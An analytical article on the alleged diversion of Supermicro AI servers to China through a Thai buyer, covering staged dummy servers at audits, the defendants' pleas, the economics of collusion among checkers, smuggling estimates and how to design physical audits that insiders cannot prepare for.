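Prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), citing unnamed sources, identifies it as OBON Corp of Bangkok, a key company in Thailand's national AI effort, and lists Alibaba among several end customers. Reuters said in *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify this or reach OBON. Alibaba denies having any business relationship with OBON, Supermicro or the brokers, or ever using banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Quartz (2026) noted in May that US authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing.

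### How much went to China

According to the prosecutors' statement, Company-1 bought roughly $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give this figure as the value of the diverted servers, but prosecutors give a value only for those diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers assembled in the United States allegedly went to China. In the same statement, an FBI official describes a conspiracy to sell "billions of dollars' worth" to Chinese buyers, so prosecutors evidently believe the total is much higher, but they don't give one.

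The statement also does not give the number of servers. Greg Lui, the California reseller, allegedly paid about $280,000 each for his H100 servers, and the newer B300 servers in the Keelung case cost around $500,000 each at American prices. At those prices, $510 million would buy between about 1,000 and 1,800 servers, and $2.5 billion between 5,000 and 9,000. The version published by the US Department of Justice in Washington quotes another FBI official as referring to "hundreds of servers". That looks too low, and the New York version, which the office updated later, quotes him as saying "significant quantities" instead.

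The pace in the spring of 2025 also stands out. Spread evenly over two years, $2.5 billion comes to about $24 million a week. Gerut describes the period from late April to mid-May as three weeks, which works out to $170 million a week, about seven times the average. An honest customer can take a large delivery all at once, but it needs a place to install and power the servers.

### Winning approval inside Supermicro

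To get these orders approved, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false documents and sent false messages presenting Company-1 as the end user. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which is based on the indictment, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds removed and undermine the reviews. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity for everything it was buying.

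On this account, Supermicro's compliance staff correctly noticed that a customer was growing too fast, and they stopped shipping until someone could explain the growth. Part of the explanation came from two colleagues, one of them a co-founder who sat on the board. Compliance staff who doubted the orders would have had to press him about his own customer.

The leases would have had to cover 50 megawatts for 5,000 servers, at 10 kilowatts per server, the figure that fits the altered quotation in the Keelung case. That is 500 times the power Chief Telecom reportedly first quoted to Flying Tiger. A site with that much power would be hard to hide and fairly easy to confirm independently.

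### The August 2025 audit

In August 2025 Supermicro audited Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors say that dummy servers were in place for the audit in a warehouse Company-1 had rented, and they have published photographs of some. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers over the whole scheme. Fortune (2026) reports that the group also organised an on-site team to set them up and arranged the team's meals.

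An auditor walking through that warehouse would have seen rows of equipment that looked like Supermicro's, roughly matching the paperwork. A walk-through could not have shown whether any of it worked, or whether the servers that had left Supermicro's factory were in the building. Prosecutors did not say in their statement how many boxes anyone opened.

The use of a warehouse deserved more scrutiny, because the buyer had told Supermicro that it would use the servers but then showed them in storage. There can be innocent reasons, such as a data centre that is running late, but servers lose value quickly even in storage. If an owner writes off $510 million of servers evenly over five years, they lose about $8.5 million in value every month, whether or not anyone switches them on. If Company-1 had really kept that spring's deliveries in boxes, it would have lost about $25 million by the August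 audit and $60 million by the December inspection.

Even an auditor who believed every label had reason to ask when and where the servers would start running. The answer would have led the auditor back to the leases, which prosecutors say were false.

The audit also came late. By August, the servers shipped in April and May had allegedly been in China for about three months, so an honest audit could at most have stopped the next shipment. A false report that the servers were in place would have given Supermicro a reason to keep selling.

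### The "friendly" auditor

DIGITIMES reported after the arrests that one defendant had coordinated with a "friendly" auditor to avoid scrutiny of the data centres where the servers were supposed to be. Neither version of the Justice Department's statement mentions this. According to Nonpro Archive's reading of the indictment, prosecutors allege that Chang worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

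It is less clear what the auditor knew. The indictment charges only Liaw, Chang and Sun. "Friendly" could mean that the auditor knew the servers were gone, or that Chang expected him not to look very hard. A lazy auditor might be more useful to someone running a fraud, because he would know nothing about it that he could reveal.

### The December 2025 inspection

The Commerce Department carried out its post-shipment verification in December. Prosecutors say that some of the dummy servers from August reappeared at a warehouse Company-1 had rented, and that Sun and another broker, identified as Broker-1, prepared them beforehand. The two men allegedly unboxed the dummies, used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers onto them and their boxes, and repacked them in Supermicro boxes.

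Surveillance cameras recorded the two men doing it, and the Justice Department has published stills that show them working beside large cardboard boxes. In its statement, the department does not say who owned the cameras or when investigators obtained the recordings.

The boxes were labelled, and each held something that looked like a server with its own serial-number sticker, so the Commerce officer would have found a number in both places an inspector normally looks. It is unclear from the statement whether the stickers came from the real servers. If they did, every number could have matched Supermicro's dispatch list, and a more careful comparison would only have made the officer more confident.

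Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express. If the answers and the boxes are both what an officer expects, he learns very little about where the servers are. But the officer did leave with a record of what Sun told him, which would be very useful once investigators had seen the recordings.

It is unclear whether the officer believed any of it. Gerut writes that the replicas served to fool the Commerce Department, but prosecutors said only that the group staged them "in an attempt to pass" the inspection. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, about three months after the inspection. Investigators may have begun to suspect Company-1 before they arranged the visit or because of it.

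Supermicro's auditors in August and government inspectors in December examined the same replicas. If both had photographed the machines closely, shared their records and compared the pictures, they might have noticed the same dent under two different serial numbers, which could have exposed the deception. There is no public record that anyone made this comparison.

The recordings can show that two men prepared replicas for inspection, which is hard to explain innocently, but they cannot show where the real servers were. Prosecutors need other evidence for that, and they say the defendants used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers Company-1 should order, where in China to send them, and how to hide this from Supermicro's compliance staff and the US authorities.

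As far as the public record shows, neither inspection found the missing servers, but together they made the alleged fraud more expensive and easier to prosecute. Without inspections, the group would have needed only false paperwork. To pass these two, it needed thousands of replicas, a warehouse to keep them in and a crew to arrange them, and every worker on that crew was a possible witness. A false end-user statement might conceivably be a misunderstanding, but thousands of staged replicas are much harder to explain that way.

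### What Sun has admitted

Sun and Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 before Judge Edgardo Ramos. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars* reported that Liaw was free on a $5 million bond and that the trial would begin on 2 November.

On 8 October, Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts under an agreement with prosecutors. Three correspond to the charges in the March indictment: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods from the United States and to defraud the United States. The fourth concerns obstruction of justice. Newly unsealed court documents made the plea public the next day, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*.

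Sun has therefore admitted that he conspired to send these servers to China without a licence and so, in effect, that he agreed with at least one other person to do it. Press reports of the plea do not give his own account in court. They take the details of the December staging and the false statements from the indictment, so he may not have admitted each of them.

His plea does not establish anything against Liaw or Chang. Prosecutors still have to prove that they directed Company-1's orders and worked to lift the compliance holds, and that Chang arranged the auditor and helped with the leases. Liaw denies the charges. The most serious count carries a maximum of 20 years in prison.

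Sun may testify at Liaw's trial. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he will be sentenced on 8 September 2027 and that the details of any cooperation remain undisclosed. Liaw's trial should be over by then, and courts often wait to sentence a defendant who is going to testify. The timing is consistent with Sun testifying but does not prove that he will.

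### The trial still to come

Liaw's trial will not start before March 2027. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the delay came on 10 June, when Liaw's lawyer told the court that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. The lawyer argued that the company's response could include documents material to the defence. Internal emails, for example, might show who asked for the compliance holds to be removed and why, which could help either side.

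Supermicro is not a defendant. It put Liaw and Chang on leave on the day of the arrests and ended Sun's contract, and it has since cut its remaining ties with them. The company says the alleged conduct broke its policies, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that the men deceived the company too. The prosecutors' account supports him, since they say the defendants staged the dummy servers to deceive Supermicro's compliance team. After an internal review, the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

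Investigators have kept looking beyond the three defendants. On 2 December, *Nvidia, Employees Subpoenaed in DOJ Probes Into Illegal AI Chip Exports* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState relaying CNN's reporting, said the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia and some of its employees for material on Supermicro and Megaspeed. The department's sources said Nvidia and the employees have cooperated, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said the subpoenas do not mean Nvidia has done anything wrong.

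Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations over server purchases. Its home affairs ministry complained on 13 November that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

Chang has not answered the charges. US authorities called him a fugitive in March, and he had still not appeared in court when Sun pleaded guilty in October. His absence makes it harder to learn how the audits failed, because the allegations about the auditor, the access arrangements and the leases mainly concern him. The jury at Liaw's trial may hear about those allegations only as far as prosecutors can connect them to Liaw.

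## Why collusion defeats several checks at once

Companies guard against dishonest employees through separation of duties, dividing tasks so that no one person can complete a transaction alone. One employee vets the buyer, another inspects the site and a third approves the order. The AI server trade also divides the work between companies, as Nvidia and Supermicro did in the Keelung case.

Dividing checks among several people gives full protection only if they act independently, so that when one person misses a bad order, the next is no more likely to miss it. The collusion alleged in Keelung and New York would have removed that independence.

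### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose three checks each miss 10 per cent of bad orders, meaning orders whose servers the buyer intends to divert. If the checks are independent, the probability that a bad order gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, so about 10 out of 10,000 bad orders get through.

Now suppose the checkers collude on 2 per cent of bad orders and work honestly on the rest. All 200 of the colluded orders get through. The other 9,800 face three real checks, which miss about 10 of them. The total is 210, or 2.1 per cent, which is 21 times as many as before. In general:

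**share missed = c + (1 − c) × mⁿ**

Here *c* is the share of bad orders on which the checkers collude, *m* is the share that an honest check misses, and *n* is the number of checks.

| Arrangement | Missed without collusion | Missed with collusion on 2% of bad orders |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks, each missing 10% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| A fourth check by the same circle | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| A fourth check by an outsider | 0.01% | 0.21% |
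| Three checks, each missing only 1% | 0.0001% | 2.0001% |

Adding a fourth check by someone in the same circle stops only nine more bad orders out of 10,000, while adding one by an outsider who is no better at the job stops 189 more. Training the original three checkers until each misses only 1 per cent stops about 10 more, because better training does not stop the orders they have agreed to pass.

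These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often checkers collude on server orders. But even a low rate matters. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of bad orders, collusion on one bad order in a thousand doubles the number that get through. The rate may also rise over time, because a dishonest buyer who finds a helpful manager will probably take the next order to the same person.

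Honest checkers can also fail together if they all rely on the same document. If an inspector, a compliance reviewer and an approver all read the same altered power quotation, their three reviews amount to one check. Supermicro's compliance staff were allegedly in a similar position when they questioned Company-1's growth and got part of the explanation from the accused. The number of signatures on a file therefore overstates the protection, and it is more useful to count only the signatories who got their information from separate sources.

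### The supervisor who can take a bribe

Jean Tirole published the first study of bribes in a three-level hierarchy in 1986, as Kofman and Lawarrée note in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996). In models of this kind, a principal owns a business but lacks the time or knowledge to watch it closely. An agent does the work and knows something the principal does not. A supervisor can find out what the agent knows and report it. In the server trade, the assembler is the principal. The buyer is the agent and knows where the servers will end up, which the assembler does not. The employee who inspects the site is the supervisor.

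In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, the agent gains π by keeping the secret, so he will pay the supervisor up to π for a false report. Prosecutors in Keelung put this gain at about $21 million. The principal could outbid the agent by paying the supervisor π for the truth, but the principal would then give away everything the truth was worth to him.

Kofman and Lawarrée propose sending two supervisors at the same time and comparing their reports. If one tells the truth and the other lies, the truthful one can prove his report with evidence and collects a reward R, and the liar suffers a penalty P. The agent offers each supervisor a side payment B to lie. The table gives the first supervisor's payoff and then the second's.

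| | Second tells the truth | Second lies |
|---|---|---|
| **First tells the truth** | 0, 0 | R, B − P |
| **First lies** | B − P, R | B, B |

If the second supervisor tells the truth, the first has no reason to lie if P is at least B. If the second lies, the first does better by exposing him if R is larger than B. When both conditions hold, each supervisor does at least as well by reporting honestly, whatever the other does. The agent has to bribe both and will spend at most π in total, so B can be at most half of π, or about $10.6 million on the Keelung figures. No employer is likely to promise an inspector that much for turning down an order, but this figure is a worst case, and the alleged insiders at Keelung reportedly gained far less.

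Nvidia and Supermicro both sent people to Chief Telecom in September 2025, which was a little like this arrangement. But the method works only if the two supervisors cannot communicate, and Kofman and Lawarrée add that collusion becomes more likely when the parties interact repeatedly. Chang of Nvidia, who denies the charges, and Lin of Supermicro had allegedly communicated about the order before the visit. Press accounts mention no reward that either could have earned by contradicting the other.

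Sending two supervisors every time is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée also ask whether the principal can send the second only sometimes, after the first has reported. They find that collusion survives whether the principal always or never tells the supervisors who is first and who is second. It breaks down if he sometimes tells the second supervisor his position and keeps the agent uncertain. A supervisor who knows that he is second, and that the first has lied, is sure of a reward for exposing the lie. He will therefore demand a larger bribe than the agent, who has already paid one, can profitably offer.

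*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) shows that raising the punishment for the person under audit also raises the bribe he may offer the auditor. A buyer who faces 20 years in prison will pay more for a clean report than one who faces a fine. The paper also compares internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but are assumed never to collude, and shows that the best contract may include random external audits. That assumption is generous, because an outside auditor is unlikely to stay independent if the people under audit can choose him, as allegedly happened with the "friendly" auditor in the New York case.

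A supervisor can also help without lying. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a supervisor who misreports what he found from one who takes money to stop looking. The second kind is harder to punish because, if an auditor later finds the servers missing, the supervisor can say he was careless, and his employer may struggle to prove anything worse.

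### When the commission does the work of a bribe

An employee who earns commission on an order he helps to vet has a reason to approve it even if nobody offers him anything. Adding commission to the model, and assuming that he thinks only of money and punishment, honest reporting pays when:

**reward for reporting a problem + chance of being caught × penalty ≥ side payment + commission**

Most employers do not reward sales staff for reporting a problem, though some governments pay whistleblowers. Without a reward or a bribe, the condition is that the expected penalty must at least equal the commission. If the commission is $63,000, roughly what Lin reportedly received, and the employee thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least as bad for him as losing $630,000. At a 50 per cent chance, $126,000 is enough. Losing a well-paid career and going to prison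 could easily be worse than losing either amount, but a manager who thinks nobody will ever look may give the penalty almost no weight.

Nvidia has argued that its employees have "every incentive to work diligently with customers" on compliance, according to The Business Times. This is plausible for employees on a fixed salary, who take on risk for no extra pay if they approve a bad order, but less convincing for anyone whose pay rises with each approved order. Nvidia also said that it sells mainly to well-known partners, including server assemblers, who help it ensure that sales follow US rules. Its compliance therefore depends partly on the incentives of those partners' sales staff.

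Many employees would refuse a bribe without calculating whether it would pay. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, study a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To deter collusion, the principal has to reward both kinds for refusing bribes, which can cost more than the collusion does. A company might therefore reasonably tolerate a little collusion. This is worrying for export controls because the company does not bear the main loss. An assembler receives the full price of a diverted server, whereas an honest refusal loses it the sale. The government wants the inspector to refuse, but the assembler decides how to pay the inspector.

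### What auditing standards concede

Financial auditors have long acknowledged that collusion can defeat their checks. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the body that oversees auditors of US-listed companies, makes management responsible for preventing and detecting fraud. Under an older standard, PCAOB's *AU Section 316A*, an auditor cannot obtain absolute assurance of finding a material misstatement, partly because fraud often involves collusion or falsified documents. PCAOB's former wording on due care stated more specifically that even properly planned and performed audit procedures may be ineffective when a company's staff and outsiders conceal something together. ISA 240, the international equivalent, also warns that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive.

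These standards all concern false figures in accounts, but a diversion scheme need not produce any. If Company-1 ordered and paid for $2.5 billion of servers, Supermicro's sales figures could have been correct while the servers were in China. A clean audit opinion is therefore poor evidence of where the hardware went.

Auditors can also use the concession as an excuse. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a 2022 statement by staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, warned that auditors with the wrong outlook on their fraud duties could be less sceptical and so less likely to find fraud. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* advises auditors to back up management's explanations with confirmation from third parties, a specialist's work or documents from independent sources. In Keelung, though, the obvious third party was Chief Telecom, whose project manager is himself a defendant.

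### What fraud examiners find

Collusion appears to be common among the employee frauds that investigators solve. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collected 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories for *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the largest regular survey of fraud by employees. Two or more people took part in 49 per cent of the cases.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Median loss per month |
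|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Frauds by three or more people cost almost six times as much as those by one person. The median loss was also higher when an employee colluded with a customer ($372,000) than with other employees ($200,000). ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls more easily. But bigger frauds may need more people, so these figures do not prove that collusion caused the extra loss.

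More surprisingly, the median duration is 12 months in all three groups, although collusive frauds would be expected to last longer if collusion disables checks. Perhaps each additional participant also raises the chance that someone talks. The best-hidden collusive frauds may also never have reached an examiner, in which case their true median duration is longer.

Tips uncovered 43 per cent of all the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit found 15 per cent, management review 13 per cent and external audit only about 2 per cent. Among the 143 cases from the Asia-Pacific region, tips accounted for 52 per cent and external audit for none. These figures combine frauds by groups and by individuals, so they do not give detection rates for collusion alone. They do suggest that an annual external audit is one of the least productive ways to catch insiders.

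Fraudsters also created false physical documents in 39 per cent of cases and altered real ones in 33 per cent. An unusually close association with a vendor or customer appeared in 17 per cent of all cases and 29 per cent of corruption cases. This warning sign is hard to use in a sales department, where a close relationship with the customer is often part of the job.

The sample has serious limits. ACFE asked its certified examiners to describe the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. Small frauds are therefore probably underrepresented, and undetected frauds are missing. Only 2,402 of 10,276 responses were usable. The United States and Canada supplied 43 per cent of the cases, while Taiwan supplied four cases and Singapore three. The survey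 covers fraud against the employer, so it may not include schemes that bring the employer more sales.

### How rare are such schemes?

The Keelung prosecution may be the first known case in which an Nvidia employee faces legal action over the black-market trade, according to The Business Times. Insider collusion may be more common than the known cases suggest, because a scheme that succeeds doesn't lead to an indictment. The public knows about this one because it failed after customs officers in Taiwan asked for a permit. Estimates of total smuggling give some idea of how much smuggling the known cases could leave out.

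CNAS (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases of AI chip smuggling. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Smuggled chips would have made up about 10 per cent of the AI training capacity China acquired that year at the median estimate, but the share could be anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent.

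Epoch AI's more recent *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and gives a higher estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100. The median would be roughly a third of China's total computing power, excluding what Chinese companies rent abroad.

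Epoch AI, a research group, estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted that total for error and scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers inside China by the volume each handles, which gave 700,000. The two estimates support each other less than they appear to, because the second borrows from the CNAS model and some of the same chips probably appear in both.

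The first calculation depends heavily on the detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that has been discovered. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 per cent, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a note to the same report gives the upper limit as 60. For the same known cases, a rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80.

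Two cases also account for most of the alleged total. The New York Supermicro case makes up about half, and Megaspeed, which had not been charged when the US inquiry became public, makes up nearly 40 per cent. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the at least 136,000 chips the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the missing 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, which Epoch AI's model allows for.

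Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on indictments. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. At $280,000 to $500,000 per server, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 6,400 to 11,400 servers, or 51,000 to 91,000 chips. Countries often record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, so the gap is consistent with smuggling on this scale but does not prove it. C4ADS (2026), a report from a Washington research organisation, used Chinese government records, along with trade and corporate data, to trace three likely routes into China, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions.

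None of these estimates gives the share of smuggling that involved insiders. Epoch AI lists 12 alleged diverters, and the New York case appears to be the only one in which prosecutors have charged a supplier's own people, though it accounts for about half of the computing power allegedly diverted. The list predates the Keelung indictment. It also includes a broker known as William, whose $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory site inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI leaves out attempts that are known to have failed, so the order presumably passed the inspection. It is unclear how, and an outsider could have deceived honest inspectors.

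Any estimate of the share of schemes that involve insiders depends on whether insiders make a scheme easier or harder to find. Suppose insiders took part in 10 of 100 known schemes. If investigators find 25 per cent of schemes without insiders but only 5 per cent of those with them, there were 360 schemes without insiders and 200 with them, so insiders took part in 36 per cent. If the extra participants instead make a scheme easier to find, and investigators catch half of those with insiders, the share falls to about 5 per cent. The known cases fit either estimate, so they cannot support the claim that collusion is rare.

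Nvidia has publicly argued that diversion makes little sense. "Smuggling is a nonstarter," a spokesperson said after Taiwan detained its manager in July, and Jensen Huang had earlier said he had seen no evidence of AI chip smuggling. The Business Times reports that the company has since softened its tone. The argument has some merit, because the owner of a smuggled server cannot easily ask the maker for repairs. But buyers in China have reportedly paid around twice the American price for B300 servers, which suggests they want the machines even without support.

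That premium is also the best evidence that the controls have some effect, since buyers wouldn't pay double for servers that were freely available. But it also increases π, the gain from keeping the destination secret. The scarcer the controls make these servers in China, the more a smuggler can afford to pay an insider for a false report.

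## Designing a physical audit that insiders cannot prepare for

A seller cannot outbid smugglers for every employee's loyalty, but it can limit what a disloyal employee can sell. Before a post-delivery audit, an insider can offer the buyer a sympathetic auditor, the date of the visit, the serial numbers the auditor will ask for, a warning about the test, or a chance to alter the findings. The audit is hard to prepare for if nobody connected with the sale controls any of these.

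### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's work has a reason to write a favorable report. The best evidence of what happens when this arrangement changes comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that the researchers ran there with the state's pollution regulator.

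Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution in their water and air. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years running. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the prices plants reported, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

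The researchers put a random half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of the findings. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors, judged by these re-checks, earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

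The colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported airborne dust above the legal limit at 7 per cent of those plants, but the colleges found it at 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules made false reports of compliance about 80 per cent less likely.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The terms of the job therefore seem to have mattered more than the auditors' character. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up. Those plants faced the heaviest penalties, which included losing their electricity.

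Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Some auditors kept filing false reports under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect could fade over time if the re-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

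A seller of AI servers, or a regulator, could copy the random assignment, the pooled fee and the re-checks, since the conflict of interest is the same. The re-checks would need some changes because servers can be moved. At a factory, a second reading ten days later is a fair test of the first, but if a second team finds that servers have gone after ten days, the first auditor may still have told the truth. A re-check of servers therefore has to follow within a day or two, or rely on evidence that the first auditor collected from the machines.

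There is also much more money to tempt an auditor. The Gujarat fee was worth about $900, while in the Keelung case a single server allegedly resold for about $287,000 more than it cost. A bonus for accuracy would have to be very large to compete with a share of that. Random assignment therefore probably matters more for servers than it did for factories, because a buyer can't easily bribe an auditor whose name he learns only when she arrives.

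Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* is the most developed proposal for auditing AI chips abroad. Importers would have to hire a private audit firm accredited by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau would approve the firm's audit plan and could penalise the firm for not carrying it out. Candidates include the big accountancy firms and inspection companies such as SGS, and competition between them should lower costs.

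Under this arrangement the importer still picks the auditor, which is what did the damage in Gujarat. Gujarat's regulator also certified auditors and could strike them off, but competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly. Large international firms may be more careful because they have more reputation to lose than a small Gujarati firm, though Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough without oversight. The bureau could fix most of this by assigning a firm from its accredited list and having importers pay into a common fund. Importers could then no longer shop around, and each new auditor would need time to learn the site.

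### Who knows the date

A surprise visit guards against staging. Whoever allegedly set out the dummy servers for Company-1 must have known that inspectors were coming.

Government inspectors often cannot arrive unannounced. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, describes the normal procedure for an end-use check. A specialist in the bureau notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the inspector then arranges the visit through the US embassy and the host government. People in several organisations may therefore know the date before the inspector sets out.

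The sales contract can give a private auditor more freedom. It could allow a visit on any working day at an hour's notice, and the auditor could book her own travel without telling the seller's local office. Data centres restrict entry, so somebody has to let her in, but that can be the security desk rather than the project manager who looks after the buyer. The seller can still announce the odds of a visit, as the researchers in Gujarat did with their 20 per cent, because a known risk deters people even when the date is secret.

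Some surprise visits will waste the cost of the trip because the only person with access to the right room is on holiday, and honest customers may resent the intrusion. Surprise also does little against a buyer who keeps replicas in place all year, though that buyer has to keep paying for the space.

A buyer might instead borrow real servers for the day of the audit. He would expect to be left alone after passing, so the auditor should sometimes come back two days later.

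### Who picks the servers

An auditor rarely has time to test every server, so she tests a sample. She should draw it from the assembler's dispatch list, or from a chip registry if one exists, and never from the machines in the room. Suppose a buyer ordered 130 servers, sent 74 abroad, and kept the other 56 running in its racks. An auditor who walks in and picks five machines will find five genuine servers every time. If she instead picks five serial numbers at random from the list of 130 and asks to see those machines, at least one will almost certainly be missing.

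The chance that all five are present is 56/130 × 55/129 × 54/128 × 53/127 × 52/126, or about 1.3 per cent. The sample therefore includes at least one missing server 98.7 per cent of the time. In general:

**chance of drawing a missing server = 1 − C(N − a, n) ÷ C(N, n)**

Here *N* is the number of servers on the list, *a* is the number missing, *n* is the number drawn, and C(N, n) is the number of different samples of *n* servers that can be drawn from the list.

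Smaller diversions are harder to catch. If only 13 of the 130 are missing, a sample of five includes at least one of them just 41 per cent of the time, and the auditor has to sample 26 to reach 95 per cent. The size of the order matters much less than the share that is missing, so with a tenth missing from an order of 1,300, she needs 29.

These odds depend on keeping the draw secret. A buyer who learns the five numbers the day before has to produce only those five servers, and the chance of catching him falls from 98.7 per cent to zero. Somebody far from the site should make the draw once the auditor is inside, and the buyer should get minutes rather than days to find the machines. The short deadline is hard on an honest operator with untidy records, whose staff may spend an afternoon looking for a server that is really there. A reasonable rule would let them keep searching while the auditor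 stays with them.

### What test the auditor applies

The arithmetic so far applies only if the auditor can always tell when a server is missing. She can if its space in the rack is empty, but if a replica fills the space, the result depends on how well she can recognise replicas.

Suppose the auditor only looks at cases and labels, and recognises a given replica 5 per cent of the time. If 74 of the 130 machines are replicas, her sample of five will contain between two and three on average, and she will catch at least one about 13 per cent of the time. That figure is optimistic because it treats each replica as an independent chance of detection. Replicas from one workshop probably look alike, so an auditor who is fooled by the first will accept the rest. Her chance of catching any is then just under 5 per cent.

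| Replicas among 130 servers | Servers tested | Perfect test | 5% test, each replica a fresh chance | 5% test, all replicas fool her alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 5 | 98.7% | 13.4% | 4.9% |
| 74 | 130 | 100% | 97.8% | 5% |
| 13 | 5 | 41.5% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 13 | 26 | 95.3% | 12.3% | 4.8% |
| 13 | 130 | 100% | 48.7% | 5% |

When the replicas are all alike, inspecting all 130 servers takes 26 times as much work as inspecting five but barely improves the result. A better test helps far more. A test with an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting each replica inspected would succeed 81 per cent of the time with five servers. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore improve the test before enlarging the sample.

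Replicas are easiest to expose when the auditor has them perform a task. Each of the tests below can be cheated, so she should combine them.

| Test | What it rules out | How a buyer might still cheat | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the server on | An empty case, or dead parts | Hide a cheap computer inside that lights the lamps and shows a convincing screen | Give the machine real work |
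| Measure its power use under load | A cheap computer | Add a heater that draws the same current | Check that the power goes into calculation |
| Run a set workload | A machine without the right chips | Pass the problem over the network to a real server elsewhere | Disconnect the network first |
| Read the identity from the chips | A genuine server from some other order | Alter the software so that it reports a false number | Start the machine from her own drive, or use device attestation |

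For the workload test, the auditor brings a calculation with inputs chosen that morning and an answer she already knows. She sets a time limit that only eight chips of the declared type could meet. A correct answer within that limit is strong evidence that a working server of the right kind is in front of her. If the number from the identity reading matches the dispatch list, it ties the server to the order. Device attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a cryptographic response, makes that reading much harder to fake.

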